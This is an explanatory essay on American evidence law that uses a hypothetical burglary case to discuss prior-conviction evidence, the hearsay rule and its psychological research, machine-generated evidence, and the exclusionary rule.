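The rule against character evidence has several exceptions. Cole may call witnesses to say that he is honest, but the prosecutor may then offer evidence to rebut them. A defendant may sometimes offer evidence of the victim's character, such as to support a claim of self-defence. Separate rules admit a defendant's earlier sexual offences in cases of sexual assault and child molestation. Past acts are also admissible for any purpose other than proving character, such as showing motive, knowledge, a plan or identity. If the burglar had removed the glass with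 treacle and brown paper both four years ago and in this case, the prosecutor could use the earlier conviction to identify Cole. The difference between showing that he has a distinctive method and showing that he is a burglar can be small, and lawyers spend a great deal of time arguing about it.

One fear behind the ban is that jurors overestimate how well a person's past behavior predicts what they did on a given occasion. The psychologist Walter Mischel reported in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that measures of people's traits seldom correlated above about 0.3 with their behavior in a particular situation. Critics replied that traits predict behavior much better over many occasions, but a trial usually concerns a single occasion.

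Criminal records raise a further problem, which doesn't depend on psychology. In an invented example, half of all guilty burglary defendants have an earlier burglary conviction, compared with one in a hundred members of the public. A juror who compares those figures will multiply the odds that a defendant with such a conviction is guilty by 50. But the police often look for burglars among people they have caught before, so innocent defendants also tend to have records. A juror who has already allowed for the fact that the police charged the defendant therefore risks counting the record twice. If 40 per cent of innocent burglary defendants have an earlier conviction, that juror should multiply the odds by only 50/40, or 1.25.

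The other fear is that jurors will convict a bad person on weak proof. Lempert's 1977 article treats this as a change in how much the jurors would regret a mistake. Suppose a juror thinks it ten times as bad to convict an innocent man as to acquit a guilty one. She should convict only if the probability of guilt, p, satisfies

p > 10 × (1 − p)

which means p must be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Now she learns that Cole is a burglar. She thinks prison would be less of an injustice to him, and counts a wrongful conviction as only twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The threshold drops to 2/3, or about 67 per cent. Her estimate of the probability may be perfectly accurate throughout.

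A court could try to cure overestimation by giving jurors good statistics about reoffending, but this would do nothing for a juror who has stopped minding whether the defendant is innocent. (The law professor Chris Sanchirico defends the character rule on different grounds, to do with people's incentives to obey the law.)

### When the defendant testifies

Cole can lose much of this protection if he testifies. Under Rule 609, a prosecutor may use a testifying defendant's convictions to attack his truthfulness, which lawyers call impeachment. The jurors are allowed to treat the old burglary as a reason to doubt Cole's claim that he was asleep, but not as a reason to think he is a burglar.

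The supposed connection between felonies and lying is loose. Northeastern Law Magazine's *In My Opinion* traces it to the idea that anyone who breaks the law has "lied" to society, and notes that convicted felons once could not testify at all. Rule 609 also requires jurors to make a psychologically odd distinction. Jurors who learn that an accused burglar has burgled before will find it difficult to think only about his honesty.

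In an experiment published in 1985, Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks tested whether people follow the usual instruction to use a defendant's prior conviction only in judging his credibility. They gave 160 adults a summary of a trial for car theft or murder in which the defendant testified. The summaries differed in what they revealed about his record, and those that mentioned a conviction included the instruction.

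| Previous conviction | Participants who voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None mentioned | 42.5% |
| A different crime | 52.5% |
| Perjury | 60% |
| The same crime | 75% |

A previous conviction for the same crime did nearly twice as much damage as one for perjury. If participants had followed the instruction, perjury would have done the most damage, since it is the only one of these crimes that consists of lying in court. Their ratings of the defendant's credibility hardly changed with his record, so they were apparently using the record to decide what he had done.

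If jurors convict more often after hearing about a defendant's record, that doesn't prove their verdicts are less accurate. A previous conviction for the same crime is some evidence of guilt, and nobody knows how much more often jurors should convict because of it. Jurors also seem to distinguish between kinds of record. In an English simulation by Sally Lloyd-Bostock (2000), participants thought guilt more likely if the defendant had a recent conviction for a similar offence, but slightly less likely if it was for a dissimilar one, compared with hearing nothing about his record. People who simply wanted to punish a bad man wouldn't have responded that way. In a simulated American civil trial, a witness's conviction affected how jurors reasoned but changed neither the outcome nor the witness's credibility.

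### Real trials

*Taking a Stand on Taking the Stand* (Eisenberg and Hans, 2009) used data from more than 300 criminal trials in four large American jurisdictions. Judges and jurors had filled in questionnaires about the strength of the evidence, so the study could compare cases that looked about equally strong. Sixty per cent of defendants without criminal records testified, compared with 45 per cent of those with records. When defendants with records testified, jurors learned of the record in about half the trials. According to FindLaw's *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense*, jurors were extremely unlikely to learn of it when the defendant did not testify.

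Dorf on Law's *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (2009) reports that when a record was admissible, jurors became significantly less reluctant to convict in marginal cases but did not find the defendant less credible. The credibility result matches the 1985 experiment, even though these jurors heard whole trials and sent real people to prison. The effect in marginal cases would be consistent with a record working partly by lowering the standard of proof, but also with it being moderately useful evidence, which can only change a verdict when the case is close.

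In *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths of the Criminal Justice Process* (2011), the philosopher Larry Laudan and the evidence scholar Ronald Allen argue that lawyers have greatly exaggerated the harm of telling juries about a defendant's criminal record. They point out that juries convict defendants with records more often than defendants without them even when nobody tells the jury about the record. Prejudice caused by hearing about a conviction can't explain that part of the gap. Perhaps more of these defendants are guilty, or jurors guess that a defendant who doesn't testify has a record. Laudan and Allen also doubt that mock-jury experiments are a good guide to real trials, and argue that past crimes are useful evidence and that excluding them helps guilty people go free.

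They are right that a simple comparison of conviction rates exaggerates the effect of disclosure. But other features of trials hide some of the effect. Defendants with the worst records have the most reason to stay silent, and judges are supposed to exclude the most inflammatory convictions, so the records jurors do hear about should be milder than average. Overall conviction rates also include many cases that the other evidence would have decided anyway, while Eisenberg and Hans found the effect in close cases. A record may also be less useful to jurors if the police already relied on much of the same information to choose the suspect.

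I find neither side's statistics decisive on accuracy, because they don't reveal which defendants were guilty.

England and Wales have moved some way towards the policy Laudan and Allen favour. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a prosecutor may use a defendant's previous convictions for the same kind of offence to show a propensity to commit it, unless this would make the trial unfair. Parliament changed the law for every court at once, so it is hard to separate the new rule's effect on verdicts from the effects of other changes.

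### The cost of staying silent

A defendant with a record can usually hide it by not testifying, but jurors notice when he doesn't give his side of the story. The law forbids them to treat his silence as a sign of guilt. In *The Silence Penalty* (2018), Bellin combines earlier experiments, data from real trials and a new simulation with 400 mock jurors. He concludes that silence substantially reduces a defendant's chance of acquittal, about as much as a revealed record does. This also encourages guilty pleas, since a defendant with a record expects to be penalized at trial whether or not he testifies.

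This weakens the case for Rule 404 as it works in practice. Jurors don't hear that Cole is a burglar, but they don't hear his alibi from him either, and they may guess why. Roberts cites a study of people later exonerated by DNA evidence, in which 91 per cent of those with previous convictions had not testified. Their lawyers most often cited fear of impeachment as the reason. The study leaves out innocent defendants who testified and were acquitted, so 91 per cent is probably too high for innocent defendants in general, but it does show that the threat of impeachment keeps some of them from testifying.

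American rule-makers have recently tried to reduce this threat. Rule 609 treats defendants more protectively than Rule 403 does. A judge may admit an ordinary felony conviction against a testifying defendant only if its value in showing untruthfulness outweighs its prejudicial effect, so a tie means exclusion. Under the proposed amendment, the value would have to outweigh the prejudice "substantially". No court attaches numbers to these words, but if "substantially" meant at least double, and the danger were 10 on some scale, the tests would compare like this:

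| Test | Value needed for admission |
|---|---|
| Rule 403 | More than 5 |
| Rule 609, felony conviction of a testifying defendant | More than 10 |
| Rule 609 with the proposed amendment | At least 20 |

Crimes of dishonesty, such as perjury, would still come in automatically. Convictions more than ten years old already face the strictest test.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the committee's reasons for the change. The committee reviewed the case law and found that many courts were misapplying the existing test by admitting convictions that were inflammatory or similar to the crime charged. In the 1985 experiment, convictions for the same crime influenced people most. Appeal courts seldom correct these mistakes because, under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Luce v. United States*, a defendant who stays silent because of a bad ruling cannot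 challenge it on appeal.

The committee had already rejected proposals to abolish Rule 609 or to ban impeachment with any conviction that didn't involve falsity. Fourteen of the fifteen public comments on the milder version strongly supported it. In *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 609* (2026), the national association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL) backed the change but said it would prefer a complete ban on impeaching defendants with their convictions. In May 2026 the committee approved the amendment seven to two, with the Justice Department in favour. The Standing Committee above it agreed unanimously and sent the proposal to the Judicial Conference (2026), which makes policy for the federal courts.

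The Conference's senior executive arm then intervened, and the Justice Department abruptly withdrew its support for the proposal, according to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*. The U.S. Courts had listed 1 December 2027 as the date the change could take effect. About 35 states largely copy the federal rules, so the proposal's failure would matter well beyond the federal courts. The existing test remains in force for now, so if Cole tells a federal jury that he was at home asleep, he still risks their learning about the other burglary.

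## Are second-hand statements too unreliable for a jury to hear?

Cole's neighbour is ready to tell the jury under oath what the untraced passer-by said about Cole and the window. She may be honest and have an excellent memory, but she didn't see Cole herself.

### When is a statement hearsay?

Under Rule 801, the judge has to settle three points. First, there must be a statement, which is something a person said, wrote or did in order to assert a fact. The passer-by's words qualify, and so would pointing at Cole's front door when somebody asked who did it, but a police dog's barking does not. Second, the declarant must not have made the statement while testifying at this trial. Third, the prosecutor must be offering it to prove that it is true, as he is here, because the remark is useful against Cole only if Cole really climbed out of the window.

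The same words can therefore be hearsay for one purpose and not for another. Suppose Cole's lawyer suggests that the neighbour gave the police Cole's name out of spite. The prosecutor can then offer the passer-by's remark to explain why she named him, which it does whether or not it was true. If Cole sues the passer-by for slander, he has to prove that the man made the remark, and he isn't offering it as true. In the burglary trial, though, jurors are supposed to use the remark only to explain why the neighbour named Cole, not as evidence of what he did. The experiments on prior convictions suggest that people are bad at this.

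Rule 801 also exempts some statements that fit the definition. If Cole boasted to the neighbour that he had done it, she can repeat the boast in court, because the objection that he couldn't question the speaker doesn't apply when he is the speaker. Another exemption covers some earlier statements by people who do testify, and it has just become wider. Suppose the police find the passer-by, and at the trial he swears that he saw nobody. Jurors could previously use his remark to the neighbour as a reason to doubt him, but not as proof that Cole was at the window, because he hadn't made it under penalty of perjury in a formal proceeding. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that the amended rule drops that requirement, so jurors can now use the remark as proof. The change appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments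 to the Federal Rules of Evidence* and took effect on 1 December 2026. Because the passer-by is now in court, Cole's lawyer can ask him which story is true.

### What questioning the source can reveal

Sevier (2015), in *Testing Tribe's Triangle*, lists four things that can go wrong when anybody reports an event, taken from a 1974 article by the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe. The passer-by may have misperceived the event, perhaps by mistaking another man for Cole in poor light. He may have misremembered it, although he had little time to forget. He may have been lying, perhaps because he had broken the window himself. Or the neighbour may have misunderstood him, if by "Cole" he meant Cole's brother.

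If the passer-by testified, he would be under oath and could be prosecuted for lying, and the jurors could watch him as he spoke. Cole's lawyer could cross-examine him, asking where he was standing, whether the street lamp was working, how he knew Cole, and what he was doing there at that hour. The neighbour can't answer any of these questions. Cross-examining her tests only her own hearing, memory, honesty and choice of words, even though the jury would also be relying on the passer-by not to have made a mistake.

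According to the drafters' introductory note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), the system rests on a "belief, or perhaps hope" that cross-examination exposes such faults.

### Exceptions for trustworthy statements

The federal rules ban hearsay, but *Rethinking the Rationale(s) for Hearsay Exceptions* counts 37 provisions in them that admit out-of-court statements as proof of what they assert. The usual justification is that people speaking in certain circumstances are likely to be reliable, sometimes along with the argument that a party badly needs the evidence.

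The neighbour's report may fit one of these exceptions, depending on when and how the passer-by spoke. If he described the scene as he watched it or immediately afterwards, his remark is a "present sense impression", which courts admit on the theory that he had no time to invent anything. If he was still in shock at what he had seen, it is an "excited utterance", admitted on the theory that he was too shaken to make up a story. If he mentioned it calmly half an hour later, neither exception applies. Other exceptions cover what patients tell doctors, routine business records, and what people who believe they are dying say about the cause of their death.

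These theories have little support from psychology. *Review of Scientific Literature on the Reliability of Present Sense Impressions* (Lau, 2016), written for the committee that drafts the federal rules, found no research that directly tested the exceptions for immediate or excited remarks. General research on lying offers some support, since a good lie takes mental effort and is harder to produce under time pressure. But people can still lie under time pressure, and some psychologists think that people with something to gain lie by default and need time to decide to be honest.

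Excitement may also make a witness less accurate. Lau reports evidence that emotion impairs perception, so the shock that is supposed to keep the passer-by from lying may also have made it harder for him to see the burglar's face properly. Sevier (2023), in *Evidence-Based Hearsay*, cites a study in which highly aroused visitors to the London Dungeon, a horror attraction, were worse at recalling what they had seen. A later study found no robust effect of stress on identifications. Sevier adds that dying people often have physical and mental impairments that affect perception and memory, and that patients admit to lying to their doctors.

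In 2014 the federal appeals judge Richard Posner wrote that the excited-utterance exception rests on "judicial habit, in turn reflecting judicial incuriosity". Hutter quotes this passage in *Letting Sleeping Dogmas Lie* and replies that there have been no widespread complaints in New York of wrongful convictions or flawed civil verdicts caused by the exception. That isn't very reassuring, because it is hard to see how anybody would find out if an untraced passer-by was wrong about Cole.

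### Three reasons to exclude the neighbour's report

The exceptions to the hearsay rule suggest that it is mainly about accuracy. As Sevier points out, courts let juries hear biased witnesses and opposing experts and trust them to weigh what they hear, but admit only the kinds of hearsay they consider dependable. That makes sense if jurors can't be trusted to discount the rest.

A second justification concerns lawyers more than jurors. Nance (1988), in *Best Evidence Principle*, argues that the law expects each party to present the best evidence reasonably available. If the neighbour's account were enough to convict Cole, the prosecutor would have less reason to pay for a search for the passer-by, and no reason to call him if he was likely to do badly under cross-examination. Excluding the neighbour's account gives the prosecutor a reason to produce the better source. The argument resembles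 the case for withholding the easy evidence about the speeding car, except that here the lawyer does the extra work instead of the juror. Even if jurors were very good at weighing hearsay, it would still be better for them to hear from the passer-by himself.

The third justification is that an accused person is entitled to face his accusers. The standard example, described in Sevier's 2015 article, is Sir Walter Raleigh's trial for treason in 1603. The main evidence was a confession by Lord Cobham, who was imprisoned nearby. Raleigh believed Cobham had withdrawn it and asked the Crown to produce him. The Crown refused, arguing in part that Cobham might take back what he had said. It then called a boat pilot, who testified that a man in Lisbon had told him Raleigh and Cobham would cut the king's throat. The jury convicted Raleigh in less than fifteen minutes.

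The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. For many years, courts admitted an absent witness's statement if a judge considered it reliable enough. The Supreme Court largely abandoned that approach in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). Michael Crawford had stabbed a man and claimed self-defence. His wife didn't testify, because state law let him prevent it, so the prosecutor played the jury her recorded statement to the police, which undermined his claim. The Court overturned the conviction. Justice Scalia called reliability "an amorphous, if not entirely subjective, concept" and wrote that the Constitution requires it to be assessed "by testing in the crucible of cross-examination".

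*Crawford* applies only to "testimonial" statements, which are roughly those that a reasonable speaker would expect prosecutors to use in court. These include formal statements to the police but not, ordinarily, remarks to a neighbour in the street. The prosecution can normally use an absent witness's testimonial statement as proof against a defendant only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant has had a chance to cross-examine him.

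These three justifications lead to different results if we change the facts of Cole's case slightly:

| What happened to the passer-by | If jurors overvalue hearsay | If parties must bring the best evidence | If the accused may face his accusers, under *Crawford* |
|---|---|---|---|
| He spoke to the neighbour, and nobody can trace him | Exclude | Admit | Admit |
| He spoke to the neighbour and lives nearby, but the prosecutor hasn't called him | Exclude | Exclude | Admit |
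| He gave the police a signed statement and died before Cole's lawyer could question him | Exclude | Admit | Exclude |

Defenders of the hearsay rule therefore have to say which reason they rely on. Only the first reason depends on jurors weighing hearsay badly, and it is the one psychologists have tested.

### What mock jurors do with hearsay

*Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence* (Kovera, Park and Penrod, 1992) describes an early experiment that Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos published in 1991. Participants read versions of a trial transcript in which the hearsay was strong, moderate, weak or absent, and the rest of the evidence also varied in strength. Participants said that strong and moderate hearsay had mattered more to their decisions than weak hearsay, but those who read strong hearsay against the defendant were no more likely to convict than those who read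 none.

Miene, Park and Borgida (1992), in *Juror Decision Making and the Evaluation of Hearsay Evidence*, showed mock jurors a videotaped trial containing circumstantial evidence alone, or the same evidence with a hearsay witness, an eyewitness, or both. The two witnesses reported practically identical facts. Jurors who saw the hearsay witness convicted less often than those who saw the eyewitness, and not significantly more often than those who saw neither. According to Kovera and colleagues, the experimenters thought their jurors had undervalued the hearsay.

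This counts against the idea that jurors accept hearsay uncritically, but it doesn't show that admitting hearsay would improve verdicts. If jurors give a second-hand statement almost no weight, letting them hear it does little harm but also little good.

Kovera and colleagues wanted to know whether jurors could tell good hearsay from bad. They showed graduate students part of the film *Anatomy of a Murder*, in which a lawyer discusses a defence with his client, and recorded them recalling it a day, two days or a week later. Other students, the hearsay witnesses, watched these recordings and, a day or a week later, repeated what they had learned. The experimenters could check every answer against the film. Then 162 undergraduates watched one of the eyewitnesses and, in most cases, a hearsay witness, and judged whether the lawyer had invented the defence.

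The undergraduates correctly rated eyewitnesses as more accurate than hearsay witnesses, and hearsay witnesses who had waited a day as more accurate than those who had waited a week. The one-day group had recalled 13 events correctly on average, and the one-week group fewer than 5. But the undergraduates gave all the eyewitnesses similar ratings for accuracy, although the best had recalled 30 events correctly and the worst 11. Courts routinely let juries hear eyewitnesses and exclude hearsay, which looks like the wrong way round on these results.

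One result is less favorable to critics of the hearsay rule. The undergraduates responded to how long the hearsay witness had waited before repeating the story, but they showed no sign of detecting the absent eyewitness's faults, which are what the rule is supposed to protect jurors from. Among hearsay witnesses who had waited a day, the one repeating the worst eyewitness's account got a higher average rating for quality (5.13) than the one repeating the best eyewitness's account (4.76). Only one person played each part, so this difference may reflect who was the better speaker.

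Sevier's 2015 experiments come closer to testing the problem of the absent declarant. Participants discounted faulty hearsay just as much when the fault lay with the declarant as when it lay with the witness in court. In one version, the case materials revealed that the declarant couldn't have seen what he claimed to see, so participants could take this into account. But in Cole's trial, nobody knows whether the passer-by had a clear view. Cross-examination might have revealed that he didn't, and jurors can't discount a statement for a particular flaw that nobody has discovered.

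For his 2023 article, Sevier replicated the main findings with new participants recruited online. In the first study, 156 people read about a theft from a convenience store. An employee had seen the thief and identified the defendant, and the versions differed in how many times the employee's account had been retold before it reached the court. The second column below gives participants' ratings of that evidence on a seven-point scale. The last two columns are an invented calculation that assumes the employee is right 90 per cent of the time and a garbled retelling is never correct by chance.

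| Who testified | Average rating | Chance that the account is right if each retelling is 90% reliable | If each retelling is 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | 4.09 | 90% | 90% |
| The manager, who heard it from the employee | 3.23 | 81% | 54% |
| The owner, who heard it from the manager | 2.88 | 73% | 32% |
| The owner's business partner, who heard it from the owner | 2.15 | 66% | 19% |

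The ratings fall at each step, as they should, but how far they should fall depends on how reliable each retelling is. We can't tell from a rating of 2.88 whether participants discounted the owner's evidence too much or too little. Sevier concludes that the accuracy rationale is unsupported, which is fair because the rule's defenders ought to produce some evidence that jurors overvalue hearsay and mostly haven't. But that lack of evidence doesn't show that jurors weigh hearsay correctly.

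Jurors may also be less sceptical in some kinds of case. In *The believability of hearsay testimony in a child sexual assault trial*, participants read summaries in which either the child testified or an adult repeated what the child had said, and they tended to believe the adult. Kovera and colleagues warn that their results might not apply to an emotional case. They also left out cross-examination, the judge's warnings and the rest of the trial, though they argue that these would have made jurors even more sceptical. Sevier's participants were online volunteers, and at least 80 per cent of each sample had a university degree, a far higher share than among American adults.

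No experiment of this kind can test Nance's argument, because the experimenter writes the evidence and participants never see what lawyers and police would do if they could win with second-hand accounts. Lawyers and police might stop looking for passers-by, or find neighbours willing to invent a passer-by. Sevier found in *Omission Suspicion* that mock jurors notice when a lawyer seems to be hiding a witness, which might discourage the most obvious tricks. England has abolished the hearsay rule in civil cases, but Choo reports in *Defining the Scope of the Hearsay Rule in Criminal Cases* that the major common law countries still broadly exclude hearsay from criminal trials unless an exception applies.

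### Fairness to the accused

Sevier thinks the rule should protect fairness rather than accuracy. In another of his 2023 studies, 122 people read about a treason trial based on Raleigh's. Of those who read that the accuser testified in person, 52.5 per cent were dissatisfied with the trial, compared with 90.2 per cent of those who read that the Crown used his written confession instead. Most of the dissatisfied in the second group said they were more concerned about the fairness of the proceedings than about the accuracy of the verdict.

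Kovera and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants were no less satisfied with the evidence when it included good hearsay than when it included none. But all of their participants had seen an eyewitness testify, whereas Sevier's saw the Crown convict a man of treason on a document while his accuser stayed away. Perhaps people object to hearsay mainly when it replaces the accuser's testimony in court.

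Sevier suggests excluding only hearsay that intentionally accuses one of the parties of wrongdoing. Other hearsay would normally be admitted unless a judge found it too prejudicial. He tested this in a small pilot study, where 124 participants read about a murder trial. They considered the trial less fair when a witness repeated an absent brother-in-law's accusation, whether he had made it to the police or in confidence to a friend. Under Sevier's rule, Cole's jury wouldn't hear the neighbour's report, and the passer-by's excitement would make no difference. Such surveys can show what the public will accept as fair, but Cole's right to question his accuser presumably shouldn't depend on their results.

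The pilot study also included a phone company's report placing the defendant's phone near the murder. Participants considered a trial with this report about as fair as one in which the brother-in-law testified, even though the company's representative hadn't prepared the report and admitted that its coordinates might be wrong.

### Machines can't be cross-examined either

Border officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the US-Mexico border, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the country illegally. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had read the coordinates from a GPS device and typed them into Google Earth, which placed a labelled tack north of the border. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the tack wasn't hearsay, because under Rule 801 only a person can be a declarant. The court accepted that the tack was a clear assertion and would have been "classic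 hearsay" if a person had put it there.

Roth, in *Machine Testimony*, thinks this leaves a gap. A machine doesn't forget or have a dishonest character, but its programming may lead it to give false results, its output may be ambiguous, and it may analyse the data wrongly. Expert systems have reached different conclusions from the same scientific evidence. Treating the programmer as the declarant doesn't solve the problem, because the programmer may not know what the software will report in a particular case. Human expert testimony doesn't always help either, because an expert who merely reads out a result can be questioned without anyone examining how the machine produced it.

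The law already has this difficulty with routine records. Under the exception for business records, a shop's receipt can prove a purchase without the cashier's testimony. In Vanderbilt University's *How to cross-examine a machine in court* (2019), the law professor Edward Cheng says that such records get "something of a free pass", because once they are admitted, the other side has no real equivalent of cross-examination. In criminal cases, however, the Supreme Court has required the individual analyst to testify about a laboratory report. Cheng doubts that this helps much, since a laboratory treats every sample alike and the useful questions are about its general procedures.

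Roth would rather give the other side ways to find a machine's faults than extend the hearsay ban to machines. An oath can't make a breath-testing device more reliable, and courts turned to machines partly because human witnesses are so fallible. Before the trial, a defendant's lawyers could run the program with different inputs, much as they would put hypothetical questions to a human expert. They could also see records of its earlier results and, where necessary, its source code. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules postponed action on its proposed Rule 707, which covers machine-generated evidence, to study it further.

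## Why throw out reliable evidence because of how it was obtained?

The necklace in Cole's garage has none of the weaknesses of a second-hand statement. Nobody needs to cross-examine it, and the victim can testify in court that it is hers. A court that suppresses the necklace accepts a greater risk of a wrong verdict to serve a purpose outside the case, and American judges have changed their minds about what that purpose is.

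### From integrity to deterrence

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches but doesn't specify what courts should do with evidence from such searches. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court held that federal prosecutors couldn't use papers that officers had taken from a man's home without a warrant (a judge's written permission to search). The Court wrote that if they could, the Amendment's protection "might as well be stricken from the Constitution".

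*Weeks* bound only federal courts, but state courts hear most criminal cases. The Supreme Court extended the rule to the states in 1961, in a case Mangino (2026) retells in *Mangione Ruling Spurs Re-Examination of Exclusionary Rule*. Cleveland police wanted to search Dollree Mapp's home for a suspect, and she refused to let them in without a warrant. They came back with a fake one, found obscene material and arrested her.

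The Court gave two reasons for throwing out the evidence against Mapp. The first was deterrence, since exclusion is meant to compel respect for the Constitution "by removing the incentive to disregard it" (National Constitution Center, *Mapp v. Ohio*). The second was "the imperative of judicial integrity" (*Mapp v. Ohio / Excerpts from the Majority Opinion*). The Court reasoned that if a criminal goes free, "it is the law that sets him free", and that a government undermines itself when it ignores its own laws.

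These reasons support different rules. A court concerned about its integrity should exclude evidence from an illegal search even if exclusion would deter nobody, but a court that wants to deter the police should admit the evidence in that case.

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court chose deterring police misconduct as the reason for excluding evidence. Police in Burbank, California, had applied to search several homes for drugs after a tip from an informant of unproven reliability. Several prosecutors reviewed the application, a judge signed the warrant, and the officers found large quantities of drugs. Other judges later decided that the application did not justify a search. The Supreme Court let the prosecution use the drugs anyway. It called suppression a "judicially created remedy", not a personal right of the defendant. The officers had done what the law required,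 so the majority saw no misconduct to deter.

The good-faith exception doesn't protect officers who lie to the judge, or who rely on a warrant so poorly supported that no reasonable officer would trust it.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed suppression further in *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006). Detroit police had a valid warrant to search Booker Hudson's home for drugs and guns. The law required them to announce themselves and wait a reasonable time, but they waited only three to five seconds before opening the door. The Court ruled five to four that the evidence they found could be used. Justice Scalia called suppression "our last resort, not our first impulse" and argued that the value of deterring a violation depends on how much the police gain from it. Searching without a warrant can produce evidence that police couldn't otherwise get. Entering a few seconds early gains them almost nothing,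 except where they fear violence or the destruction of evidence, and in those cases the law already lets them skip the wait.

In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an Alabama officer arrested Bennie Dean Herring on a warrant listed in a neighbouring county's computer, then found drugs and a pistol. A court had recalled the warrant five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority held that suppression requires misconduct that is deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent, or in some cases recurring negligence. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, defended "a more majestic conception" of the rule as a restraint on the whole government. She also argued on the majority's own terms, rightly it seems to me, that the threat of losing evidence would give police a reason to keep better records.

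Critics also object to how the Court weighs the exclusionary rule's harms against its benefits. A FindLaw commentary on *Hudson* notes that the justices usually count every conviction lost because of the rule as a harm, but count only the extra deterrence in the type of case before them as a benefit. A fair comparison would measure both over the same cases.

### Evidence that leads to other evidence

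Suppose the police also find a pawnbroker's receipt in Cole's garage. They visit the pawnbroker, who remembers Cole trying to sell a silver dish. If courts suppressed only the receipt, the police could search illegally for leads and then build a case from what those leads produced. Courts therefore also suppress evidence derived from an illegal search, which lawyers call "the fruit of the poisonous tree".

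The exclusionary rule has exceptions. If a customer had already told the police about the pawnbroker, the prosecutor can call the pawnbroker because the police had an independent source. The Supreme Court recognised this exception in 1920. Another exception covers evidence that the police would inevitably have discovered. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective persuaded a murder suspect, in his lawyer's absence, to lead police to a girl's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area, and the Court admitted evidence about the body because they would have found it anyway. Courts may also admit evidence if its connection to the violation has become too weak to justify excluding it, for example when the police find a witness through an illegal search and the witness later freely decides to testify.

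The recent prosecution of Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, shows how finely courts can divide the evidence. Police detained Mangione in a Pennsylvania restaurant and searched his backpack there without a warrant. According to Mangino, a New York judge suppressed a gun magazine, a phone and other items from that search. But he admitted a gun and a manifesto that officers found in the same backpack at the police station, where they may list a suspect's belongings without a warrant. (In August 2026, AP's *Luigi Mangione expected to plead guilty in federal case in UnitedHealthcare killing* (2026) reported that he was expected to plead guilty in the separate federal case.)

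The exceptions for independent sources and inevitable discovery are meant to leave the police where they would have been if they had obeyed the law. This is fair to the prosecution, but it means an officer risks little by searching illegally, because the court excludes only evidence the police wouldn't have obtained lawfully.

### Taking away the reward

Suppressing illegally obtained evidence is supposed to deter illegal searches, as an invented example shows. An officer values a conviction at 100 points, and each search takes effort that he counts as a loss of 2 points. One illegal search in five finds enough evidence for a conviction. If courts admit the evidence, a search is worth an average of 18 points to him (100 ÷ 5 − 2). If they always suppress it, a search is worth −2 points, so he has no reason to do one.

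Suppression has to be nearly certain to deter him, though. If courts suppress the evidence only half the time, perhaps because the other violations go unnoticed, the search is still worth 10 − 2, or 8 points. He will stop only when the chance of suppression exceeds nine in ten. Suppression can never take away more than the search produced, but lawmakers could set a fine high enough to make up for the violations that nobody notices. If half of all violations came to light, any fine above 36 points would be enough.

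Four out of five searches in this example find nothing, so there is no evidence to suppress. The rule can still benefit the people searched, because the officer doesn't know in advance which garages contain stolen silver. If he stops searching illegally, he also stops the searches that would have found nothing.

The deterrence argument depends on the officer wanting a conviction. Police sometimes search people to harass them, to take drugs or guns off the street, or to find out who supplies whom, and suppression does little to discourage these searches.

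To be deterred, the officer must also foresee losing the evidence. He may not hear about a ruling that comes months after the search, or may not understand it. Myron Orfield interviewed 26 Chicago narcotics officers for a study published in 1987 and found that losing evidence did teach them the law and encouraged them to use warrants. But officers also told him that police sometimes lied in court to avoid suppression.

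Finally, the evidence must be useless to him once a court suppresses it, and it seldom is. As *Leon* recounts, prosecutors may use illegally obtained evidence to contradict a defendant who testifies, and to question witnesses before a grand jury, the body that decides whether to bring charges. The government may also use it in some civil cases. And only the victim of an illegal search can have the evidence suppressed, which gives investigators a reason to search one person illegally for evidence against another. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), an investigator working with the tax authorities had taken a banker's briefcase so that agents could copy the papers inside. The Court let prosecutors use the resulting evidence against one of the bank's customers, because the briefcase wasn't his.

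*The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* (Tokson and Gentithes, 2025) argues that the good-faith exception creates perverse incentives. The Supreme Court has extended the exception to officers who rely on a statute or an earlier decision later held invalid. When a new surveillance technology appears, police can therefore claim to rely on an old law written for something else and collect as much data as possible before a court stops them. Police did this with mobile phone location records, and courts often admitted the records even after the Supreme Court had required warrants for them.

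Tokson and Gentithes examined 5,531 cases from three sample months in 2015, 2018 and 2021, of which 1,161 contained a ruling on whether to suppress evidence under the Fourth Amendment. More than one in eight of these rulings applied the good-faith exception. In nearly 30 per cent of the decisions that applied it, the court never decided whether the search was legal, so officers learned nothing from them about what the law allows. These figures probably understate the exception's effect, because defendants who expect to lose don't ask for suppression.

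### How many guilty people go free?

Dallin Oaks published the first major empirical review of the rule in 1970. He compared police records from Cincinnati before and after *Mapp* and found no clear change in arrests, convictions or seizures of property for the offences that depend most on searches. He concluded that the data neither proved nor disproved a deterrent effect. Such an effect is hard to measure because nobody records the illegal searches that the police decide not to make.

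Cases that prosecutors lose are much easier to count. The federal government's research institute claimed in 1982 that the exclusionary rule had a "major impact" on felony arrests in California. Davies (1983), in *Hard Look at What We Know (and Still Need to Learn)*, found this claim greatly exaggerated. Prosecutors rejected only 0.8 per cent of felony arrests because of illegal searches. They rejected 2.4 per cent of drug arrests for this reason, not 30 per cent as the institute had suggested, and less than 0.3 per cent of other felony arrests. Cases lost at later stages brought the total to about 2.35 per cent of arrests, which Davies considered a high estimate.

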